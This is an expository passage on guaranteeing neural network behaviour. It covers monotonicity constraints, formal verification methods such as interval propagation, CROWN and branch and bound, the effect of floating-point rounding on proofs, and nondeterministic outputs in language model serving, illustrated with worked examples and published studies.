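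Narayan and Zhao prefer lattice models, which store an output for each corner of the input space and interpolate in between. The invented alarm has two readings, so its lattice has four corners, with values of −1 at (0, 0), −1.5 at (1, 0), 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). The lattice is monotonic in x1 only if raising x1 from 0 to 1 never lowers the stored value. The step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers it by 0.5, so the fault is visible in the stored values. Training can enforce the right order directly. But the number of corners doubles with each input, and 20 inputs give more than a million. Developers therefore combine many small lattices, each with a few inputs.

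An additive model gives each input a curve of its own and adds up the results:

score = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + …

The model is monotonic in an input exactly when that input's curve never falls, and a plot of the curve shows the input's effect for every patient. But because the model is additive, the effect of one reading can't depend on another. The invented alarm is not additive, since the effect of x1 depends on whether x1 is above or below x2.

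Developers who want an unrestricted network can instead penalise wrong slopes during training, as *DIM* (2025) does. Polo-Molina and colleagues point out that no penalty can guarantee the right direction everywhere, because training checks the slope only at sampled points. A guarantee therefore requires checking the finished network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that deciding whether a ReLU network always responds in the right direction is co-NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Polo-Molina and colleagues check the network by measuring the slope at many points and using a limit on how fast the slope can change to cover the space between them.

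Building the direction into the network avoids this check and need not reduce accuracy. On a dataset about reoffending, Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% accuracy with a monotonic network of 37 parameters. An earlier network with 23,112 parameters, trained with penalties and then checked, reached 68.8%.

### Asthma and law school

The best-known case of a wrong direction comes from a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One model, a set of readable rules, included a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the treatment that kept them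 alive. The project's neural networks were more accurate but had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers chose not to use them on patients because nobody could tell what else the networks had learned.

Caruana and co-authors returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with an additive model that also allowed some pairs of inputs to interact. It was at least as accurate as the collections of decision trees they compared it with, and a doctor could see the effect of asthma in the model and remove or change it.

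Ordinary test data would not have exposed this error. Patients in a test set from the same hospitals received the same care, so a model that predicted low risk for asthma would have scored well, and correcting it would have made the score slightly worse. A monotonic constraint would have prevented asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but since the data favored a negative effect, the fitted effect would have been zero. That is still wrong for patients with asthma who don't get intensive care.

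In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) found wrong directions in much simpler models. They used records of American law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from just two inputs, undergraduate grade average and score on the LSAT admission test. At an LSAT score of 15, their neural network predicted a higher chance of passing for a grade average of 2.7 than for one of 3.5. At a grade average of 2.5, it predicted a higher chance for an LSAT score of 10 than for one of 15. Few of the 19,064 students in the training set had such combinations.

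An additive model with both directions fixed had a test accuracy of 94.97%, compared with 94.89% for the network. The difference is about four students in the test set, so test accuracy couldn't be used to tell a model that penalises good grades from one that never does.

Wang and Gupta also used records of Taiwanese credit card customers. An unconstrained model predicted a lower risk of default for customers five or six months behind on a payment than for those two or three months behind. Only 122 customers in the training data were three or more months behind. With all 24 inputs, fixing the directions reduced test accuracy from 82.0% to 80.9%. Wang and Gupta attributed the drop to chance, but it amounts to about 70 of 6,000 test cases, which seems too many for chance when both models were tested on the same cases.

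Later evidence also suggests that the loss was real. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared decision-tree models with and without fixed directions on five credit datasets. On the Taiwanese data, the constraints lowered the AUC by about 1%, more than chance would explain. On the two largest datasets, the loss averaged 0.2% or less. The loss was largest for Polish companies at risk of bankruptcy, where Koklev fixed the direction of 41 of the 64 inputs. There, the AUC fell by 2.4% on average, and the Brier score, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, rose by about 13%.

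### Who decides that a direction is right

A constraint that looks obvious can be false. Both low and high potassium in the blood can stop the heart, but a risk score that must never fall as potassium rises can't rate a low level as more dangerous than a normal one. The dose of many drugs poses the same problem, because too little doesn't work and too much is toxic. The invented alarm avoids this problem because its readings run from normal to abnormal, but somebody had to decide what counts as abnormal before anyone could state the constraint.

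For other inputs, the right direction depends on how people will use the prediction. A hospital forecasting deaths under its current care should let asthma lower the predicted risk, but a doctor deciding whom to send home should not. The law-school data could have a similar problem. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a grade average of 2.7. An average of exactly 2.7 would then mostly indicate that a student went there. If that university's students did well on the bar exam, a model that preferred 2.7 to 3.5 could fit the data, but it would be unfair to the applicant with the better grades.

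Wang and Gupta would impose the constraint anyway, as a rule of fairness that holds regardless of the data. That is a legitimate reason, and a drop in accuracy doesn't count against it as it would against a claim about who will pass the exam. They also warn that the rule covers only the constrained inputs. A model that never penalises a school for being poor may still give poor schools lower scores on average, because of other inputs correlated with poverty.

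In practice, people choose directions using both theory and data. Koklev relied on economic reasoning and earlier research, checked each direction against the training data, and left ambiguous inputs unconstrained. Delaney and colleagues were also cautious and constrained only displacement and momentum. Banks in the European Union have less freedom because, as Polo-Molina and colleagues explain, the law requires their internal credit models to give plausible and intuitive estimates, and the regulator wants someone to check how each input affects the output.

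The best argument for explicit constraints is that people can dispute them. A doctor who knows nothing about neural networks can read that the score never falls as potassium rises, and object before the hospital uses the model. Developers can also train the model with and without the constraint and look at the patients for whom the two versions give different scores. If an unconstrained network learns the wrong direction, people may not notice until it harms someone.

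This works only if people who can recognize a false constraint see the list. If nobody objects to a false constraint, the guarantee makes matters worse, because the model applies the error to every patient and new data cannot correct it.

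## Proving properties of a network after training

By restricting a network's weights from the start, designers can limit its slope or ensure that its output only rises or only falls as an input increases. Most networks have no such restrictions, so anyone who wants a guarantee about one must derive it from the trained weights. Programs called verifiers automate this.

### The verification problem

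A verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a property that the output should have. It tries to decide whether

f(x) has the property for every x in X.

The set of inputs and the property together make up the specification. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, state the property in reverse, as most verifiers do, by describing the unsafe outputs instead of the safe ones. The verifier then searches the set for a counterexample, an input that produces an unsafe output. If it can show that there is none, it has proved the property. It may also fail to reach an answer because it runs out of time or its method is too coarse.

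A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier can still be useful because its proofs are valid, but nobody can rely on an unsound verifier's proofs.

For many tasks, nobody can write the specification users most want. Bollig notes that an image classifier should recognise dogs, but that anyone who could define mathematically which pictures show dogs probably wouldn't need a network. Researchers therefore verify narrower properties, for example that small changes to a picture don't change its predicted class, or that a lending model ignores a sensitive attribute.

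Specifications can be more ambitious when the inputs are physical quantities. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions. The paper proved that none of the 42 networks checked for this property ever outputs "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

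Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, was false for 35 networks. The verifier had found an error in the specification. The networks' behaviour was acceptable because they are strongly biased towards repeating their previous instruction, which may have been to turn.

### Passing a box through the alarm

Suppose ward staff want to know whether the invented hospital alarm sounds for every patient with x1 between 0.5 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.6 and 0.9. The two formulas for its score give a minimum of 0.1 in this box, at (0.5, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6), so the alarm sounds for every such patient.

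A large network has far too many formulas to list, so verifiers work through the layers instead. The simplest method is interval propagation, which computes a range for each unit from the ranges of its inputs:

- x1 + x2 lies between 1.1 and 1.7, and so does h1.
- x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 and 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2.
- s = h1 − 1.5 h2 − 1 is at least 1.1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.2 and at most 1.7 − 0 − 1 = 0.7.

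Every score in the box does lie between −0.2 and 0.7. But the alarm needs a score above 0, so this range proves nothing.

The lower limit is too low because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. The lowest h1 occurs when x1 is 0.5 and the highest h2 when x1 is 0.8, and no patient has both readings. Interval propagation keeps a range for each unit but ignores that the units share their inputs.

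These errors build up with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns two numbers into their sum and their difference. Applying it twice doubles both numbers, but interval propagation makes their ranges four times as wide. After ten such pairs of layers, the computed ranges would be 1,024 times as wide as the true ones.

A simple remedy is to cut the box into pieces and treat each one separately. The table shows this for six strips along x1, each with x2 still running from 0.6 to 0.9.

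| Range of x1 | Lowest h1 | Highest h2 | Lower limit on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 1.15 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 1.25 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 1.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.050 |

Every limit is above 0, which proves that the alarm sounds for every patient in the box. The overall limit is 0.05, below the true minimum of 0.1. With n equal strips, the overall limit is 0.1 − 0.3/n. Three strips would give exactly 0, so the proof needs at least four.

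### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used method, loses less information by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. In the alarm, the unit h2 receives z = x1 − x2, which lies between −0.4 and 0.2. Over that range, ReLU(z) never rises above the line that joins its two end points, so

h2 ≤ (z + 0.4) / 3.

The unit h1 is always on in this box, so it equals x1 + x2 exactly. Putting both into the formula for the score gives

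s ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5 (x1 − x2 + 0.4) − 1 = 0.5 x1 + 1.5 x2 − 1.2.

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.5, 0.6), where it equals −0.05. That is half as far from the true minimum as the interval limit of −0.2, because x1 now appears in both terms and partly cancels, but it is still slightly too low to prove the property. Cutting the box in two at x1 = 0.65 and drawing new lines for each half gives a limit of 0.05 in both, so the proof needs two pieces instead of the six needed with intervals.

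In a deep network, CROWN starts from the output and replaces each layer in turn by its linear limits, until only the inputs remain. The line below a ReLU can have any slope from 0 to 1, and the refinement α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to make the final limits as tight as possible.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound splits a problem into pieces and computes bounds for each one. The verifier drops every piece whose bounds prove the property, tests some inputs from the others to look for a counterexample, and splits the remaining pieces again.

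Splitting the input ranges works well when there are few inputs. It fails for images, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The verifier can instead split on the state of a ReLU unit. The alarm needs only one such split. If h2 is off, the score is x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 0.1 in the box. If h2 is on, the score is −0.5 x1 + 2.5 x2 − 1, which is also at least 0.1. Together these cases give the exact minimum of 0.1.

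Splitting on units also settles borderline cases. Suppose the staff extend the range of x1 to 1.0. The patient at (1.0, 0.6) then has a score of exactly 0, and the alarm does not sound. With n strips, interval propagation gives a lower limit of −0.5/n, which approaches 0 as n grows but never shows whether the alarm can fail. Splitting on h2 gives a minimum of exactly 0 and shows where it occurs.

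Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, was an early verifier for ReLU networks. It starts with trial values for all the units, even if some break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing that unit five times without reaching an answer. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this method as a form of branch and bound. Current verifiers combine splitting with linear bounds and, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain, process thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor (GPU).

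### What NP-completeness implies

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that a verifier may end up considering all of them, and that even Reluplex can do so in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method does it quickly in every case, and one that did would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

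Like the hardness results for Lipschitz constants, the theorem concerns only the worst case. For one ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network on average, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of states that each network's 300 units can have. Katz and colleagues found that after splits on about 10% of the units, the computed limits often fixed the states of all the others.

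Even so, those proofs took an average of 2.7 hours per network, and verification ran out of time on four of the 45 networks. Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which the organisers run verifiers on the same questions, with a time limit for each. Three verifiers settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, taking at most 116 seconds on each. The questions covered a property that Reluplex had failed to settle.

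The contest also tested verifiers on Boolean satisfiability, the problem used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Each of 100 networks encoded a logical formula with up to 100 variables, and the verifier had to determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfied it. Four verifiers solved all 100, but they would eventually fail on larger or harder formulas.

The theorem also does not apply to incomplete methods, such as interval propagation. Interval propagation takes little longer than running the network, whatever the network's size, but it often fails to prove properties that are true.

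### Steering in fog and darkness

Ghalan and colleagues verified steering networks and compared the results with simulated driving. They used the CARLA driving simulator to train four small networks to turn a camera image into a steering angle while the car travels at a constant 20 miles per hour. Two were for a highway and two for an urban arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other from a mix of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

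The input set had to contain degraded views of the road. A box around a clear image that was large enough to contain the same scene at night would also contain countless images that no camera could take. Ghalan and colleagues instead rendered each view twice from the same position, once clear and once with the full disturbance, and considered every blend of the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (disturbed − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

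The verifier then has only one unknown, the strength s, however many pixels the image has. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and applied CROWN to each. The number of pieces mattered, as it did with the alarm's strips. With only four, the limit in one case was 1.07 times the tolerance.

The tolerance comes from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164, which leaves 0.668 metres, or 2.19 feet, on each side. If a car with wheelbase L travels at speed v and holds a small steering error e for T seconds, it drifts sideways by about

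v² T² e / (2L).

Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds, based on the steering bias at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway. With this T, an error of 0.84 degrees takes up the full 2.19 feet. For each view, the verifier calculates an upper bound on how far the disturbance can move the steering from its value on the clear image. A network passes if the average of these deviations along the lap can't exceed the tolerance.

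The strength may differ between views. The arterial road had 133 views, so trying ten strengths at each would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier covered all of them, and every strength in between, in a few minutes on one GPU.

The table compares the verdicts with simulated drives at full strength. Each distance is the furthest the car strayed from the centre of its lane. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition.

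| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 1.32 ft, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed | 0.37 ft, certified | 0.85 ft, certified | 0.54 ft, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, mixed | 1.95 ft, not certified | 1.00 ft, not certified | 2.19 ft, certified |

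All six highway verdicts matched the driving. Some of that agreement is to be expected because T came from drives on the same road, although the verdicts would stay the same for a fairly wide range of T. The arterial road is a better test because Ghalan and colleagues reused T without adjusting it. Four of the six verdicts matched there.

For the two mismatches, fog and night with mixed training, Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of strengths, varying from view to view, that pushed the average to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so the mismatches are not due to loose bounds. No single strength did so, and the simulator applies one strength to the whole road. Real fog can be patchy, so testing varying strengths has some value, but fog is unlikely to thicken and thin exactly where that does the most harm.

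The results for low sun with mixed training are odder. The car strayed the full 2.19 feet and was still certified, while the same network strayed only 1.00 foot at night and was not. The verifier measures how much a disturbance changes the steering, and a network that already steers imperfectly on clear images has less margin for such changes. This network had strayed up to 1.30 feet in clear conditions.

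### Failures between the test conditions

The main finding is that a weaker disturbance can affect the steering more than a stronger one. Checking only the two ends of the range will miss this. For the arterial network with clear-only training, the average deviation at full strength was 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 in low sun, so the network would have passed a check of the full-strength images alone in both conditions. But the deviation reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog at a strength of 0.41, and 1.87 times in low sun at a strength of 0.60.

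Ghalan and colleagues say that these peaks explain why the car left its lane in both conditions. That doesn't follow, because the car was driving at full strength, where the computed deviation was within the tolerance. The full-strength calculation missed failures that had already occurred in the drives, possibly because it averages over the whole lap. A steady pull to the left on one stretch can cancel a pull to the right on another, even though either could take the car out of its lane. The "not certified" verdicts were correct, but perhaps partly by luck.

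Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures predicted there are untested. The predicted failure in fog is also marginal, because the tolerance depends on the square of T, and lowering T from 1.85 to 1.83 seconds would bring the figure of 1.01 below 1. The predicted failure in low sun, with a figure of 1.87, is much less sensitive to T.

A blend also differs from milder weather. In an image halfway between clear and night, the road is lit half by the sun and half by the car's headlights, which doesn't happen at dusk. Ghalan and colleagues found evidence that such differences matter when they first tried a standard formula for fog. The formula reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. A blend that looks like light fog could mislead in the same way.

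The study used only one simulated car, at one speed. It shows that a verifier can handle a realistic kind of disturbance once someone has reduced it to a single number, but no verifier can check how well that number represents the weather.

### What size of network verifiers can handle

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won the 2026 competition. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results for some of the networks.

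| Networks | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the verifier settled every question about it. Some of those questions allow changes to only one pixel. If the allowed changes are too small to switch a ReLU unit on or off, the unit acts as a plain weighted sum, and the verifier doesn't have to consider its on and off states separately. One benchmark in the competition makes networks harder to verify by rewriting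 them to compute the same function with more units that could switch.

The percentages don't represent typical questions either. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the people who set the questions removed those that a basic version of CROWN could prove. For the traffic signs, all 36 answers were counterexamples rather than proofs.

Transformers are difficult to verify because straight lines approximate the products inside attention layers poorly. The networks in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of images correctly. The task was to determine whether changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 could change the predicted class.

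Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but there are reasons to doubt them. ACT came tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The transformer questions are also unlikely to expose a false proof, because most cases with counterexamples were removed.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but accepting a claim that none exists usually means trusting the verifier's code. In the competition, a false proof is detected only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample or the organisers already know the answer. Ladner and colleagues recorded one wrong answer by the winner, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and 94 by NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of these were false proofs. Vibecheck, which came second, had no wrong answers, although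 the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote it in two months. Ladner and colleagues want future verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Training can make verification easier, for instance by favoring tight interval bounds. But even networks trained this way can take too long to verify. On six of them, α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 queries and left 2,994 unresolved. By comparison, certifying a 1-Lipschitz network takes almost no extra computation.

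Networks are also hard to compare when the verifier runs out of time on some images. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 in every pixel value, one of the six networks had a certified robust accuracy of 66.0%, and a wider version had 60.3%. But the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. If both networks are in fact robust on all those images, the wider one has the higher robust accuracy, at 74.6% against 72.6%.

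Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed CROWN bounds for a network with a single hidden layer and about a billion weights, which used 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU, or half that on each of two. Splitting deeper networks across GPUs in the same way made the bounds much looser. Another way of dividing the weights across GPUs left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes for each unit took up most of the memory, and neither method divides them.

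Verifying the sentence classifiers is still far from verifying a language model. The classifiers are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, however the person words the question. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a much smaller network with 4,000 parameters then classifies. The verifiers analysed only the small network, over boxes that contain several rewordings of the same sentence. In 418 cases the network gave the right class throughout the box, and in the other 662 the verifiers found a point it misclassified.

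## Whether the running model computes the analysed function

α,β-CROWN and most other verifiers prove properties of a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network that runs in a car or on a ward computes with rounded ones. A proof about the exact network applies to the running one only if rounding can't undo the property, and someone has to show that separately.

### How rounding changes a sum

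Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the default in common machine learning libraries, keeps 24 binary digits. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can't represent every whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A program that works out

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

from left to right in single precision therefore gets 0. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, it gets the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts first and computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

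Most such differences are tiny. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers whose true sum is 0 and adds them in 10,000 random orders. This gave 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.

A tiny difference can still change a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose the invented hospital alarm runs in double precision and a patient's readings are 0.1 and 0.9. Neither number has an exact binary form, and the computer stores both as slightly larger values. The exact score for the stored readings is therefore above 0, by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, and a proof about the ideal alarm would correctly show that it sounds. But the program adds the readings first and rounds the total to exactly 1, so the score is 0 and the alarm does not sound. If the program subtracted 1 from 0.9 before adding 0.1, the alarm would sound.

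### Sound for the ideal network only

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the output of the ideal network, and practically sound if they always contain the output of the deployed network. Their definition of the deployed network includes its environment, which covers the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. If the order of operations can vary between runs, a single input can have several possible outputs, and a property holds only if all of them have it.

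Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own arithmetic by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. This makes them theoretically sound, but not necessarily practically sound. Suppose a verifier bounds the sum above in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1. No step needs rounding, so both limits are 1, which is correct for the ideal sum. If the deployed program adds the 1 before it subtracts, it outputs 0, which is outside the limits. Exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because it would also give 1.

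Szász and colleagues prove that interval methods can fail in this way in any environment that permits every order of addition. The limits would be safe if the verifier added in the order that gives the most extreme result. But simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, don't always find that order, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. None of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound, including β-CROWN, one of the methods used in α,β-CROWN.

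One remedy is to make the environment always perform the same operations in the same order. Bound propagation is then practically sound if it follows that order with the same precision and rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that the verifier then needs details that standard network files leave out. Researchers can supply these details by writing the network as an ordinary computer program and verifying that, but so far this works only for small networks. According to Murray, the networks in Manino and colleagues' benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, and verifiers solve few of its problems.

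### A certificate with an allowance for rounding

Another remedy is to limit the effect of rounding for all orders at once, which Murray does for Lipschitz certificates. The rounded network has no Lipschitz constant of its own. Rounding makes its output move in small jumps, and a jump of fixed size between two inputs can break any limit on the slope if the inputs are close enough together. Murray therefore keeps the ideal network's constant and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. An input x is certified at radius r if

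margin − L × r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

for every competing class. The margin here is the one that the running network computes at x, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the ideal margin. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ limits it at every other input within r. The proof needs both because it moves from the running network to the ideal one at x, uses the Lipschitz constant to reach a nearby input, and then returns to the running network there.

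The method computes the allowances layer by layer. The first layer receives the input without error. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by at most about its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format. Its limit on each weighted sum holds for any order in which the computer adds the terms, so the order doesn't need to be known. The method assumes that the computer rounds every operation in the standard way, and Murray leaves to later work chips and software that merge several operations into one.

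The allowance for rounding hardly matters for a small network. If rounding could shift the invented alarm's score by at most 10⁻⁶ at any input, the certified radius of 0.118 at (0.4, 0.9) would shrink by less than a millionth.

Murray also tested how often certificates fail without an allowance, using an existing, formally verified certifier that assumes an ideal network and computes in exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained image networks running in single precision, a search found pairs of inputs that the networks classified differently although the certifier had ruled this out. The radii ranged from roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ and were much larger with 16-bit numbers, up to 9 × 10⁻³.

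A second search, which started from real test images and used the standard radii for these networks (0.141 to 0.3), found no counterexample to any certificate. This does not prove that none exist, but a good explanation for the result is that rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most images pass the ideal check by a far larger margin. Murray shows, as do Szász and colleagues, that deliberately altered weights can make the gap between the ideal and the running network much larger.

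With the allowance, fewer inputs can be certified. The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray could certify in single precision, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

| Task | Radius | Ideal arithmetic | With the rounding allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
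| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

Murray calls the loss small on all the tasks except CIFAR-10, though six percentage points on HIGGS is not trivial. The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because its images contain more and larger numbers, which makes rounding errors larger relative to a radius of only 0.141. The network's design is not the cause, since the 62-class character network has the same architecture.

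For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how much the two versions differed. A developer can make this measurement before deployment and use it to replace part of the worst-case allowance. If the network itself runs in double precision, the allowance does not reduce the number of inputs certified. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no inputs.

Bound propagation can lose even more. On CIFAR-10, the verifier GPUPoly had a certified robust accuracy of 41.3% in ideal arithmetic but only 3.0% after a fairly lenient allowance for rounding. Murray's method fell from 36.0% to 27.5% with measurements. A proof assistant has checked the theory behind the method, but the program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

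### Language models at temperature zero

Rounding is much easier to notice in language models because many of them use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, and they produce long answers in which each word depends on the ones before it.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token, which is a word or part of one. At temperature zero the program always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

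Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's scores for the same input varied because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software chooses how to divide up each sum according to the size of the batch. When the server is busier, the additions happen in a different order, and the scores change slightly. A common explanation had been that a graphics chip does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish, but the operations that produce an answer normally repeat exactly. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave identical results every time.

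A small change in score can swap two tokens whose scores are nearly equal. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one divergence to a score that changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single step in bfloat16 for numbers of that size. The request was running alone, and the cause was one of the chip maker's standard routines, so batch size isn't the only source of variation. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer usually changes too. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers from a busy server with reference answers. Often the first several hundred tokens matched, but after the first difference the answers seldom agreed for long.

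The effect on the substance of an answer is smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 of them and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. An average score would therefore hide almost all of the variation. Even rare changes can matter when a model's output triggers an action. In a test by Qi and colleagues, changing the shape of the batch led the model to issue a different command to another program on two of 188 requests.

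### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that run each operation on the chip, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. A system is batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same output whichever requests accompany it. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new kernels after some tuning, up from 26.

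In 2026, the slowdown from making answers repeatable depends heavily on the system. In January, Gond and colleagues reported that a server's output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the server then used the slower kernels for all 11. They proposed generating tokens the fast way, recomputing them in batches of fixed shape and discarding any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

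Later systems lose even less speed. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that most of the inconsistency comes from software switching between them. By fixing the choice of kernels in advance, they kept the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times that of an ordinary server. The built-in repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs took 1.67–10.3 times as long. Qi and colleagues instead fixed the shape of the batch, which added less than 1% to the response time of a basic setup, but their guarantee doesn't cover changes in batch size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a Chinese developer, describes batch-invariant kernels as part of the model's own software, with minimal loss of speed.

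*Vosti* (2026) goes further and proves that the serving software is repeatable. The machine-checked proof covers request scheduling and the kernels, for a fixed model and deployment and under stated assumptions. The system also passed all 5,488 tests that compared outputs bit by bit. It is faster than one of the built-in repeatable modes but slower than ordinary serving.

### Whether the server's load is part of the input

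A language model server at temperature zero can be a well-defined function or not, depending on what counts as its input. Xin and colleagues write the output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B),

where x is the user's text, s is a seed that fixes any random choices, M is the model's code and weights, D is the hardware and software, T is a set of choices fixed before the server starts, and B is everything about the current batch. If B is part of the input, there is one output per input. If it isn't, the same x can have 80 outputs.

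Joshi and colleagues raise the same question and side with users, who expect the same input to get the same answer whatever else the server is doing. That seems right for guarantees too. A hospital that asks twice about the same patient can't see or control B, so it can't use a guarantee that holds only for certain values of B. An analyst can include B in the function, but must then prove the property for every possible B. This is equivalent to Szász and colleagues' requirement that all possible outputs have the property. Batch invariance makes the proof easier because F then gives the same output for every B.

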